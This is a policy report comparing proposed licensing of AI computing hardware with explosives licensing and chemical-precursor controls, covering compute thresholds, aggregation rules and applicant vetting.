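# Lessons for AI compute licensing from explosives and chemical precursor controls

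## The controls compared and what a compute licence would cover

Compute licensing is a proposed form of AI regulation in which anyone who wanted to own, operate or rent out more than a set amount of computing power for AI ("compute") would need a government licence with conditions attached. Most of this computing power comes from specialised chips in data centres. The idea is new, but governments have for decades regulated other goods that most buyers use harmlessly and a few could use to do great damage. They license commercial explosives and control chemicals that can be used to make bombs, chemical weapons and illegal drugs.

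The argument for regulating AI through its hardware rests on three properties, set out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Large AI projects need physical facilities that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold advanced chips. Officials can count both the chips and the calculations. Explosives and chemicals have much the same properties, because they pass through a chain of manufacturers and dealers, and an inspector can weigh what is in the store, which nobody can do with an algorithm.

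### Terms from explosives and chemical law

An explosive is a material that releases its energy in a blast, like the charges a quarry uses to break rock. US law uses a slightly wider category, "explosive materials", which the U.S. Code (2013) defines as explosives, blasting agents and detonators. What the category covers is partly a matter of administrative convenience. Consumer fireworks also explode, but the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) leaves them to the agency responsible for consumer products.

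A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that can also be used to make an explosive, a chemical weapon or an illegal drug. Ammonium nitrate, a common farm fertiliser, is one. It is also dual-use, meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The farmer who spreads it on a field, rather than the merchant who sold it, is the end user. A licence is government permission, with conditions, to do something the law otherwise forbids. The merchant may also ask the buyer for an end-user declaration, a written statement of who will use the goods, for what, and whether anyone will pass them on. Diversion is the movement of lawfully made or sold goods to a forbidden user or use. Examples include theft and a warehouse worker selling a sack of fertiliser to a stranger from the back door.

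Scheduled chemicals are those on the three lists, or schedules, of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some have everyday uses. Triethanolamine, which is on the third list, is an ingredient in cosmetics and detergents.

### Four existing regimes

The US explosives regime grew out of a wave of bombings. The Treasury counted 4,330 between January 1969 and April 1970, of which 975 involved explosives and the rest were incendiary, according to figures in Liberation News Service's *Boom Power!*. In March 1970 President Nixon's *Statement About Legislative Proposals Concerning Explosives* asked for new federal crimes and much longer sentences. Congress supplied these in the Organized Crime Control Act that October, and also created federal licences for those who make, import or deal in explosives. The regulatory provisions were meant only to help the states regulate manufacture, sale and storage within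 their own borders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Explosives Statutes*. A customer who bought and used explosives inside one state needed no federal permit. In 2002 two officials told a House subcommittee that the country had an "honor system", under which anyone could walk into a dealer's premises in their home state and buy almost any quantity without a background check (*Testimony of Assistant Secretary for Enforcement Kenneth Lawson and Bradley A. Buckles*). Congress extended the permit requirement to these buyers in the Safe Explosives Act of November 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks and more than thirty years after it had licensed sellers. The requirement took effect in May 2003, and occasional users can apply for a cheaper permit that allows six purchases a year, according to ATF's *Explosives Industry Newsletter* (2003).

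Europe's controls on explosives precursors respond to homemade bombs, whose makers buy ingredients instead of explosives. The European Union made these chemicals a priority in 2008 and adopted its first regulation in 2013 (Théron, 2019). The attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 prompted a review. About 40% of terrorist attacks in the EU between 2015 and 2017 used homemade explosives, according to the European Parliament's *Tackling terrorism*. The 2013 rules let each member state choose whether members of the public needed a licence or only had to register, so controls differed between countries. These controls "have not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors", according to the preamble to their replacement, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The new regulation has applied since February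 2021. It bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations, allows licences for only a few of them, and requires sellers to obtain end-use declarations from professional customers and report suspicious transactions. The European Commission is preparing another revision, and Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)* records a public consultation on it in 2025. Great Britain controls precursors through the Poisons Act 1972, which Parliament extended to cover them in 2015. Members of the public there need a Home Office licence for the most sensitive substances.

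The Chemical Weapons Convention has a different starting point, because it binds states. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left governments free to make and store them, and Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s showed that the ban did little by itself. The convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use, and has 193 member states (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Factories that make dyes or medicines could also make the ingredients for chemical weapons, so members must declare relevant civilian plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Each state must also set up a national authority and pass its own laws, through which the treaty's requirements reach chemical companies.

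Drug precursors come under the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking. Earlier conventions dealt with the drugs themselves, but as the cocaine and heroin trades grew in the 1980s, governments agreed to monitor the supply of chemicals to illicit laboratories as well. The 1988 convention lists these chemicals in two tables and obliges its parties to prevent their diversion. A ban would have been impractical because the chemicals have many legitimate uses. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* lists medicines, flavourings, batteries, textiles, fertilisers and dyes among them. The EU applies the convention through two regulations, one for trade inside the Union and one for trade across its border. In December 2025 the Commission proposed merging them, partly to reduce the burden on firms and partly to keep up with changes in the drug market (European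 Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

### AI hardware and the example site

An accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for AI calculations. A typical server, the metal case that slides into a rack, holds eight accelerators. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of servers and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections.

These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer creates a model by having the chips process vast amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Developers measure a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Inference is running the finished model to compute an answer each time somebody asks for one. The same accelerator can do both, so possessing one, like possessing fertiliser, reveals little about how it will be used. The line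 between the two kinds of work is also blurred. Ansari points out that extra computation during inference can make a finished model more capable, and that fine-tuning, a short further round of training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

A hypothetical data centre has 50,000 H100-class accelerators in 6,250 servers. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the servers need more than 60 megawatts, excluding cooling. Each accelerator can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the site's peak is about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. A training run that achieved 40% of that peak would take around six days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

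### What a licence could attach to

At the example site, an investment fund could own the chips, a specialist operator could run the building, and a cloud company could rent the capacity to an AI developer training a model. A legislator has to decide which of these four needs the licence.

Licensing the ownership of chips is the broadest option and the closest to the US explosives permit, which a buyer needs before taking delivery. It would cover chips on a company's own premises, which no cloud provider sees, and chips not yet switched on. It would also cover weather forecasters and drug researchers with no interest in advanced AI, unless the minimum amount of compute requiring a licence were high.

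Licensing the data centre would be similar to approving a magazine, the building or container in which explosives must be stored. A data centre that draws 60 megawatts is hard to hide and cannot be moved. But its operator may know very little about what the tenants compute, whereas a magazine keeper can at least read the labels on the explosives.

A licence to rent out computing capacity would make a cloud company responsible for its customers, much as an explosives dealer is. Providers already record chip types, chip-hours and power draw for billing, and Ansari rates this information as usable for oversight today. But a customer can split one job across several providers, and a developer that uses its own chips has no provider to oversee it.

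Finally, the law could require permission for each large training run, as a town might license a particular blast regardless of who holds the explosives. This option is closest to the event that worries regulators, but it also depends most heavily on what the developer reports, because someone must forecast the size of a run before it starts. A training permit would also not settle what happens to the model afterwards. Explosives law regulates several points at once by licensing dealers, issuing permits to users and setting standards for storage. A compute regime could layer its requirements in the same way, though this would mean more paperwork for the same 50,000 chips.

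### The law in December 2026

None of the three largest jurisdictions appears to require a general licence to own accelerators. They have scattered duties instead, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes.

| Activity | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | No general federal licence | No general licence | No general licence known |
| Running a data centre | Ordinary planning, energy and environmental rules | Energy reporting for larger sites | Telecommunications licence for firms that sell hosting |
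| Renting out capacity | No general licence; a November 2026 rule concerns remote access | No licence specific to AI compute | Telecommunications licence for cloud services |
| Starting a large training run | No federal permit; California requires published safety frameworks and incident reports | No permit; notification, risk assessment and incident reporting under the AI Act | No permit known; security review and registration before some public releases |

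The US came closest to imposing a duty on domestic compute in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of very large models and operators of very large computing clusters to report to the government, but not to seek permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and bills to replace it with a federal regulator had not become law by early December 2026. Ansari reads the order as proof that a government can administer such reporting, but concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness because it relies on figures that developers supply about themselves.

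Export licences are easily confused with compute licences, but they cover only shipments abroad. Since October 2022 the US Department of Commerce has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and certain other destinations. The EU and China also license exports of listed goods. If the example site were in Texas and its owner bought all 50,000 accelerators from an American seller, the purchase would not require an export licence. The owner would need one to ship even a single rack to Shanghai. The US therefore has a working system for deciding which chips to control, and officials who process applications for them, but this system does not produce a register of who holds chips within the country.

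### Earlier uses of the comparison

Compute governance researchers have looked for precedents for what they call stock-and-flow accounting, in which a regulator would know who holds each numbered chip at any moment and would penalise undeclared transfers. Nuclear material, firearms, cars and land are all subject to roughly similar systems. So are chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although only a handful of writers have explored that precedent.

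Wasil and colleagues made the OPCW one of five case studies, alongside agreements on nuclear energy, nuclear arsenals, biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. For each, they asked what powers the governing body has and what happened when a state broke the rules. Their main finding concerns inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff until defectors exposed it. The OPCW can inspect, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and suspending Syria's rights in 2021 left the matter largely unresolved. This evidence is useful for treaties but less so for domestic licences, where the violator is a company that the state can fine or close.

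More ambitiously, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt the training of dangerous models. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. The paper treats the chemical convention as a model because its inspectors also deal with plants whose harmful and innocent uses look alike, and it proposes comparable declarations for data centres. It would also apply the annual production quota used in American drug control to chip factories. Ansari, who assesses 20 ways to govern AI hardware, gives the chemical regime only a short paragraph and finds a fuller parallel in banking, where firms must know their customers. He considers compute licensing well suited to domestic regulation, but he distinguishes licences issued by an official from licences enforced by the chip itself. He estimates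 that chip-enforced licences would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

None of these works takes explosives licensing as a case. Neither does Vermeer (2024), *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, which compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people had already proposed those models. Nuclear controls are the dominant comparison. Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons from them, but she searched only for nuclear comparisons, so her count doesn't show what share of the whole literature they make up. The comparison is attractive because nuclear technology combines great benefits with catastrophic risk and rivalry between great powers. But a nuclear inspectorate deals mostly with governments and a modest number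 of specialised facilities. Explosives and precursor officials deal with thousands of private firms that trade a commercial product every day, which is much closer to the market for accelerators. Critics of the nuclear analogy object that the two technologies differ too much, and the same objection applies to comparing fertiliser with chips. Hatz replies that if a policy would fail for AI for identifiable reasons, that is itself a lesson.

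## Deciding what needs a licence

A licensing law has to define what needs a licence. Too narrow a definition leaves dangerous goods unregulated, while too broad a one makes officials spend their time on applications from ordinary users such as farmers and hairdressers. US explosives law classifies products by intended use, EU precursor law mostly by concentration, and the Chemical Weapons Convention largely by the quantity a site handles. Rules for AI chips already use versions of all three tests.

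### Function, concentration and quantity

In US law an explosive is anything whose "primary or common purpose" is to explode. ATF publishes a list of materials that fit this definition and must revise it at least once a year. The definition takes precedence over the list, so the law covers a new blasting product even before ATF lists it. But a definition based on purpose doesn't cover explosive materials that are mainly used for something else. Ammonium nitrate is mostly used as fertiliser, so the list includes explosive mixtures that contain it but leaves out the plain fertiliser, which was the main ingredient of the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In 2007 Congress passed a separate law on ammonium nitrate sales. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 to carry it out but never finished them.

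Similarly, US export controls on chips depend partly on whether the maker designed or marketed a chip for data centres. The same criterion appears in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an account of the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This test keeps most gaming cards outside the controls, although they do the same kind of arithmetic as data-centre chips.

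EU law restricts some explosives precursors by concentration, because a chemical that is harmless enough in a household product can be dangerous when concentrated. The 2019 regulation sets concentration limits on sales to the public for chemicals on its restricted list. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair, the limit is 12% by weight, and a member state may license private buyers up to 35% but no higher. For ammonium nitrate the limit is 16% nitrogen, and member states may not license private buyers to exceed it. A second list contains chemicals that anyone may buy at any strength, such as potassium nitrate, a fertiliser also used to cure meat. Sellers must report suspicious purchases of chemicals on either list within 24 hours. This duty hardly affects honest customers, but it relies on sales staff to judge which purchases are suspicious.

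Buying in small amounts does not get round a concentration limit, because the limit applies to a small bottle as much as to a drum. The equivalent for chips is a limit on the processing power of each chip. The US measures this as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 TPP. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot lower the rating by quoting a different format. Since October 2023 the main export category for data-centre chips has started at 4,800 TPP.

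The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both lists and quantities to decide what to control. Its three schedules rank chemicals roughly by their commercial use and their relevance to chemical warfare, according to inspection guidance from the UK government (2016). Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and their immediate precursors, which have few or no other uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The convention also covers large producers of unscheduled organic chemicals, because their equipment could make other chemicals.

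| Chemical | A site must declare, per year | Inspectors may visit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except in laboratories making under 100 g for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred entry | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other entries | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
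| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 30 tonnes at one plant | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes across the site | Over 200 tonnes |

The declaration levels for Schedule 2 chemicals are exactly one-tenth of the inspection levels, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). *Thresholds*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), describes this tenfold gap as the general pattern, though the gap is less than sevenfold for Schedule 3 and there is none for ordinary organic chemicals. The gap is useful because a declaration requires some paperwork, while an inspection disrupts a working plant. Officials learn a little about many sites and visit only the larger ones. A year of low activity does not take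 a Schedule 2 plant off the inspectors' list, because the treaty text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, counts the highest of the previous three years and the firm's plans for the next.

### When a list falls behind

Drug precursors are the worst case. After governments controlled the main precursors of amphetamine and MDMA, suppliers began selling close chemical relatives that were not on any list. Most of these substances, which officials call designer precursors, have no lawful use, and suppliers make them only because they are not yet controlled. In March 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted in one session to add 18 substances to the 1988 convention, 16 of them from two families of designer precursors for synthetic stimulants. Such a decision takes full effect 180 days after governments are notified, and by then a supplier may have switched to another relative.

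The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not change between April 1997 and June 2020, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* by Kelle (2022), who was an OPCW official for part of that time. From the start, the schedules omitted novichoks, a group of Soviet nerve agents that Western governments knew about by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) recounts that these governments kept quiet about novichoks during the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. A public list of dangerous things also serves as a guide to them, however it is drafted.

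In March 2018 attackers used a novichok against the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. That summer a woman in nearby Amesbury died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made a rival proposal covering five groups the next month and formally objected to the Western one in April 2019. It later dropped its fifth group, which OPCW staff had found did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. Member states adopted both proposals in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the official notice (OPCW, 2020) and 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from novichok poisoning.

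The 27-month delay mattered less than it might seem, because the convention already banned the use of any chemical as a poison against people. Listing a chemical adds the duty to declare it and admit inspectors. The delay may still have helped Russia. States did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change, and Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018 Russia announced the demolition of the institute where former Soviet scientists say they developed novichoks.

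Chip controls have gone through the same cycle, but openly and lawfully. The first US controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia designed two versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but nearly the same processing power. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed as a criterion. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had far less processing power and fell below the new limits. Engineers can design chips to stay under a published limit, and here each side took about a year or less to respond to the other.

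### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to list whole chemical families, so that nobody can escape the controls by inventing a close relative of a listed chemical. Three of the four entries added in 2019 cover families. The fourth covers a single compound, and Costanzi and Koblentz want its relatives added too, along with another family of novichoks. How much this approach burdens industry depends on whether the family contains anything useful. The OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for novichoks, so industry had little to lose, though the US Commerce Department still asked companies in 2019 whether the additions would affect legitimate work. Banning designer drug precursors burdens industry just as little.

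No family of accelerators is comparable to the Schedule 1 chemicals, because every powerful AI chip has lawful buyers. A compute regime must therefore rely on quantity much more than the chemical regimes do.

A second approach is a catch-all clause. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. This rule cannot go out of date, but a company that handles an unlisted chemical usually has nothing specific to declare, and inspectors cannot measure intent. Kelle regards this as an inherent limit on using lists to apply a general ban, and recommended in 2022 that member states reaffirm and clarify the criterion. Catch-alls also make lawful trade less predictable, because a seller who must guess a buyer's purpose may refuse an unusual order.

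The EU AI Act also has a catch-all. The European Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk even if its developer used less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it, for example because the model has many business users. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold may argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

The US export rule of November 2026 closes a gap left by listing only physical goods. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even though shipping the same chips to China required a licence. The new rule requires an export licence when the exporter knows that the chips will supply a significant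 amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To spare ordinary business, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. Officials will now have to distinguish recommender systems from other AI running on the same chips, which is harder than checking a chip's model number.

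Governments can also shorten the listing procedure. Under the EU's 2019 precursor regulation, the Commission can change concentration limits or add a chemical to the reporting list without a new law, but adding one to the restricted list requires full legislation. That seems sensible, because it reserves the slow procedure for the measure that hurts lawful buyers most. The US acted quickly in November 2026, when the Commerce Department filed its rule for public inspection on the 16th and put it into effect on the 19th, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Data centres that already served the affected customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster says that the industry had not expected some of the changes and that they have major implications for many kinds of business.

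### The compute thresholds in force

Legislators have measured compute in three ways: the total operations in a training run (FLOP), the peak speed of a cluster in operations per second, and the combined TPP of a group of chips. The table gives the main thresholds and their status in December 2026.

| Threshold | Source | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, assess and report | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
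| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Incident reports and, for the largest companies, published safety frameworks | In force since January 2026 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar duties | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | Government evaluation before release | Not law |
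| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or a cluster of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with links above 100 gigabits per second | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | US export rule on remote access | Export licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The export rule's 12,000,000 TPP figure is the closest to a licence threshold, but it measures only what a data centre supplies to one group of foreign customers.

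The same department had set limits in TPP before. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a single buyer in many countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under a licence exception (Faegre Drinker (2025)). It also set a quota of 790,000,000 TPP for each country in the middle tier, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The example site alone would have used up such a country's quota. The department declined to set figures for later years because national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were still changing (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025)). It never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

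### From thresholds to chips and days

At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach 12,000,000 TPP. They fill 95 servers, draw about one megawatt and make up 1.5% of the example site. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so about 333 of them reach the same level. A threshold in TPP therefore accounts for faster chips, while a threshold of 760 chips would allow more computing power with each faster chip.

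To see what 760 H100s can do, suppose they achieve 40% of their peak speed during training, as in the earlier calculation for the example site:

760 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

At that rate they need about 385 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and more than ten years for 10<sup>26</sup>. The example site, with 50,000 H100s, passes 10<sup>25</sup> in about six days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 59. The American export threshold is therefore strict, because a customer just below it would need more than a year for a single run at the EU's level, with no chips left over for experiments or for serving users. That may suit a rule aimed at companies from rival countries, but using the same threshold for domestic licences would cover many organisations that no one is worried about. One is the University of Bristol, whose Isambard-AI supercomputer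 has 5,448 H100-class chips, or about 86,000,000 TPP.

The revoked order's cluster threshold errs in the other direction. Reaching the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers, so the example site would have reached only half of it. But the order did not specify a number format, and on 8-bit numbers the site's peak is 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, about 1% below the threshold. An operator could have doubled or halved its reported size by choosing a format. FLOP thresholds for training have the same ambiguity, because they count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. TPP counts them differently, which is a good reason to prefer it for licensing hardware.

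Compute thresholds become outdated in a way that chemical thresholds do not. The quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention have remained usable since 1997 because a kilogram of a toxic chemical is as dangerous now as it was then. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, as Ansari notes. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and reviewing it periodically. At the current pace, growth in training compute would offset that tenfold increase in about 20 months. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but contains no formula or automatic adjustment, and under California's law, a state department only recommends updates each year.

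Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so raising the compute threshold in step with the largest training runs will exempt models that the regulator once considered dangerous. If the threshold stays fixed, however, a growing number of ordinary models will need a licence. No threshold avoids both problems, so the law has to specify whether it is meant to cover the few most advanced developers or everyone above a certain level of capability.

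### Splitting and adding up

Any quantity threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If a domestic licence began at 12,000,000 TPP, the owner of the example site could divide its 50,000 accelerators among 66 companies, each holding at most 759. Whether this avoided the licence requirement would depend on which holdings the law added together.

The 2023 order counted machines together only if they were in the same data centre. Two data centres in neighbouring towns, each with 60,000 H100s, would both have fallen below its threshold when measured in 16-bit operations, even if their owner used them for one job. Limiting the count to one site was already unrealistic when the president signed the order, since Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres that year.

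The November 2026 rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a provider in Portugal rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Lisbon and another 500 in Porto. Each site supplies 7,900,000 TPP, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15,800,000 TPP and the provider's chips need a licence. The definition could cover many sites, because cloud companies routinely balance work and copy data between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators of several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves the affected customers from the rest, and highlights the threshold and the aggregation method as subjects for public comment.

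The published summaries also don't make clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power supplied to "companies" in the listed countries, while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could serve twenty Chinese firms with 500 H100s each and need no licence under this provision. If it applies to all of them combined, the second firm would take the data centre over the limit.

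For ordinary organic chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention adds up production across a whole site, so two plants making 150 tonnes each must declare. For those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, it counts each plant separately, so two neighbouring plants making 20 tonnes each stay under the 30-tonne threshold (NACWC reproduces both rules). It does not add together a company's separate sites. This is tolerable for chemicals because reactors in different towns cannot combine their capacity. Chips can pool their work over a network, so a compute regime that copied the site-by-site method would be easy to evade.

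Ownership is a better basis. A law that added up everything under the same ultimate parent would treat the 66 companies as one. It would still miss an operator that sold its chips to unrelated investors and leased them back, unless it also counted chips that a company controls but doesn't own. The 2025 guidance dealt with a related problem. Under it, the owner of the chips was to apply for authorisation and identify to the department any other firms that ran the building or its security.

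Customers who rent from several providers are harder to track, because each provider sees only its own share. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. On the assumptions used above, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If a regulator restarted the count every January, the count for an owner of 760 H100s would never reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because a full year's work comes to only 95% of it. The AI Act avoids this problem by counting all the computation that goes into a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, however long it takes.

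If providers reported every customer who passed 700,000 chip-hours, a tenth of the total, a customer could avoid being reported only by splitting a run among at least eleven providers and combining the results, which is slow and expensive. Under a single high threshold, two contracts would be enough. Schedule 2 uses the same arrangement, with a low level for reporting and one ten times higher for closer scrutiny. Reporting would not stop a determined customer with many front companies, and it would require a central office to add the reports together.

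## Vetting the applicant

US explosives law requires officials to check a licence applicant's managers, the staff who will handle the explosives and the place where the applicant will store them. The Justice Department's inspector general has reviewed this procedure twice, and the worst failures were checks that officials started but never finished.

### How ATF handles an application

A company that makes, imports or deals in explosives needs a federal licence, and one that only uses them needs a permit. Most government bodies need neither. ATF had 23 types of licence and permit in 2005. A dealer's licence costs $200 and lasts three years, so the fee deters few applicants.

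About 10,600 explosives licences and permits were active in October 2011, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of ATF's Explosives Inspection Program* (2013). ATF made 1,105 qualification inspections, its visits to new applicants, in fiscal year 2011. Its 624 investigators also inspected existing explosives licensees and were responsible for more than 123,500 firearms dealers.

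ATF's *Apply for a License* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2026. The applicant begins by naming two groups. "Responsible persons" have the power to direct the business's management and policies on explosives. They include owners, partners and company directors, and each must send a questionnaire, a photograph and fingerprints. "Employee possessors" are staff who physically hold explosives at work (actual possession) or control them without touching them (constructive possession), like a quarry manager who keeps the key to the magazine and sends someone else to fetch the charges. Employee possessors fill in a questionnaire but give no fingerprints.

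ATF then runs a background check on every name, using FBI records. The law bars seven categories of people. Four date from before 2002: convicted felons and people under felony indictment, fugitives, addicts and unlawful users of controlled drugs, and people whom an authority has declared mentally "defective" or committed to a mental institution. Congress added three in 2002: most foreign nationals, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and people who have renounced US citizenship. If the check finds a barred person, ATF's rules let the applicant remove or reassign that person and submit an amended application, and the applicant can still receive the licence.

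Most of these categories depend on existing records from a court, a hospital or the armed forces, so ATF seldom has to judge anyone's character or motives. This makes a refusal easy to defend, but it also means that someone with a clean record who intends harm will pass.

Next, an investigator visits and interviews the applicant, examines proof of who owns and controls the business, confirms that it has the necessary state and local permits, and checks that the magazines suit the type and amount of explosives. The licensing centre issues a licence only if the investigator recommends approval.

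The law gives ATF 90 days to act on an application, starting when it receives a properly completed one. ATF normally counts an application as complete once it has all the required information, including legible fingerprint cards and the correct fee. A refusal takes longer because ATF must give its reasons in writing and offer a hearing, and an applicant who loses there can appeal to a federal district court. Employees who fail the background check can appeal separately.

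ATF accepts renewal applications only in the last 90 days before a licence expires, and anyone who misses the date has to apply from scratch. Renewing can involve less scrutiny than applying for the first time. According to slides that ATF (2024) prepared for the pyrotechnics industry, an examiner decides whether a renewal needs an inspection. If the local office has already done an inspection, the examiner can issue the licence as soon as the responsible persons pass their checks.

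### Professional buyers in Europe

Under European law, most businesses can buy explosives precursors without official vetting. The EU's 2019 regulation lets a firm or farmer with a professional need for a restricted chemical buy it without a licence, after giving the seller proof of identity and details of the trade and intended use. Officials vet only members of the public, and only in member states that offer them licences. They consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it and whether they have a criminal record. In other member states, the public cannot buy restricted chemicals at all. In Great Britain, tradespeople likewise show proof of their trade, while private buyers must apply to the Home Office, explain the purpose and disclose convictions and relevant medical conditions.

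Treating an applicant's established trade as evidence of good faith saves officials a great deal of work. It would be useless for licensing large amounts of compute, since practically everyone who owns thousands of accelerators is a professional. A compute regime would have to vet businesses, as ATF does.

### Where the vetting failed

Less than two years after the permit requirement for all buyers took effect, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' Implementation* (2005) found "critical deficiencies" in the background checks. The FBI had identified 1,157 employees as possibly barred, but ATF had refused only 502 by August 2004. The other 655 kept their access to explosives, some for up to 14 months, because ATF had not finished their cases and people with "pending" status could keep working. One of them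 had more than 20 arrests and at least three felony convictions.

The reviewers also sampled 683 employees and found no FBI record of a check on 59 of them (9%). ATF had nevertheless cleared 25 of the 59. In another 297 cases across the whole system, the FBI could not reach a conclusion, for instance because court records were unavailable. Those cases had been pending for an average of 363 days, and ATF had sent none of them to a field office for investigation. Part of the problem was that staff had to log into an FBI database, look up each result and enter it in ATF's own system, which had structural faults and missing data.

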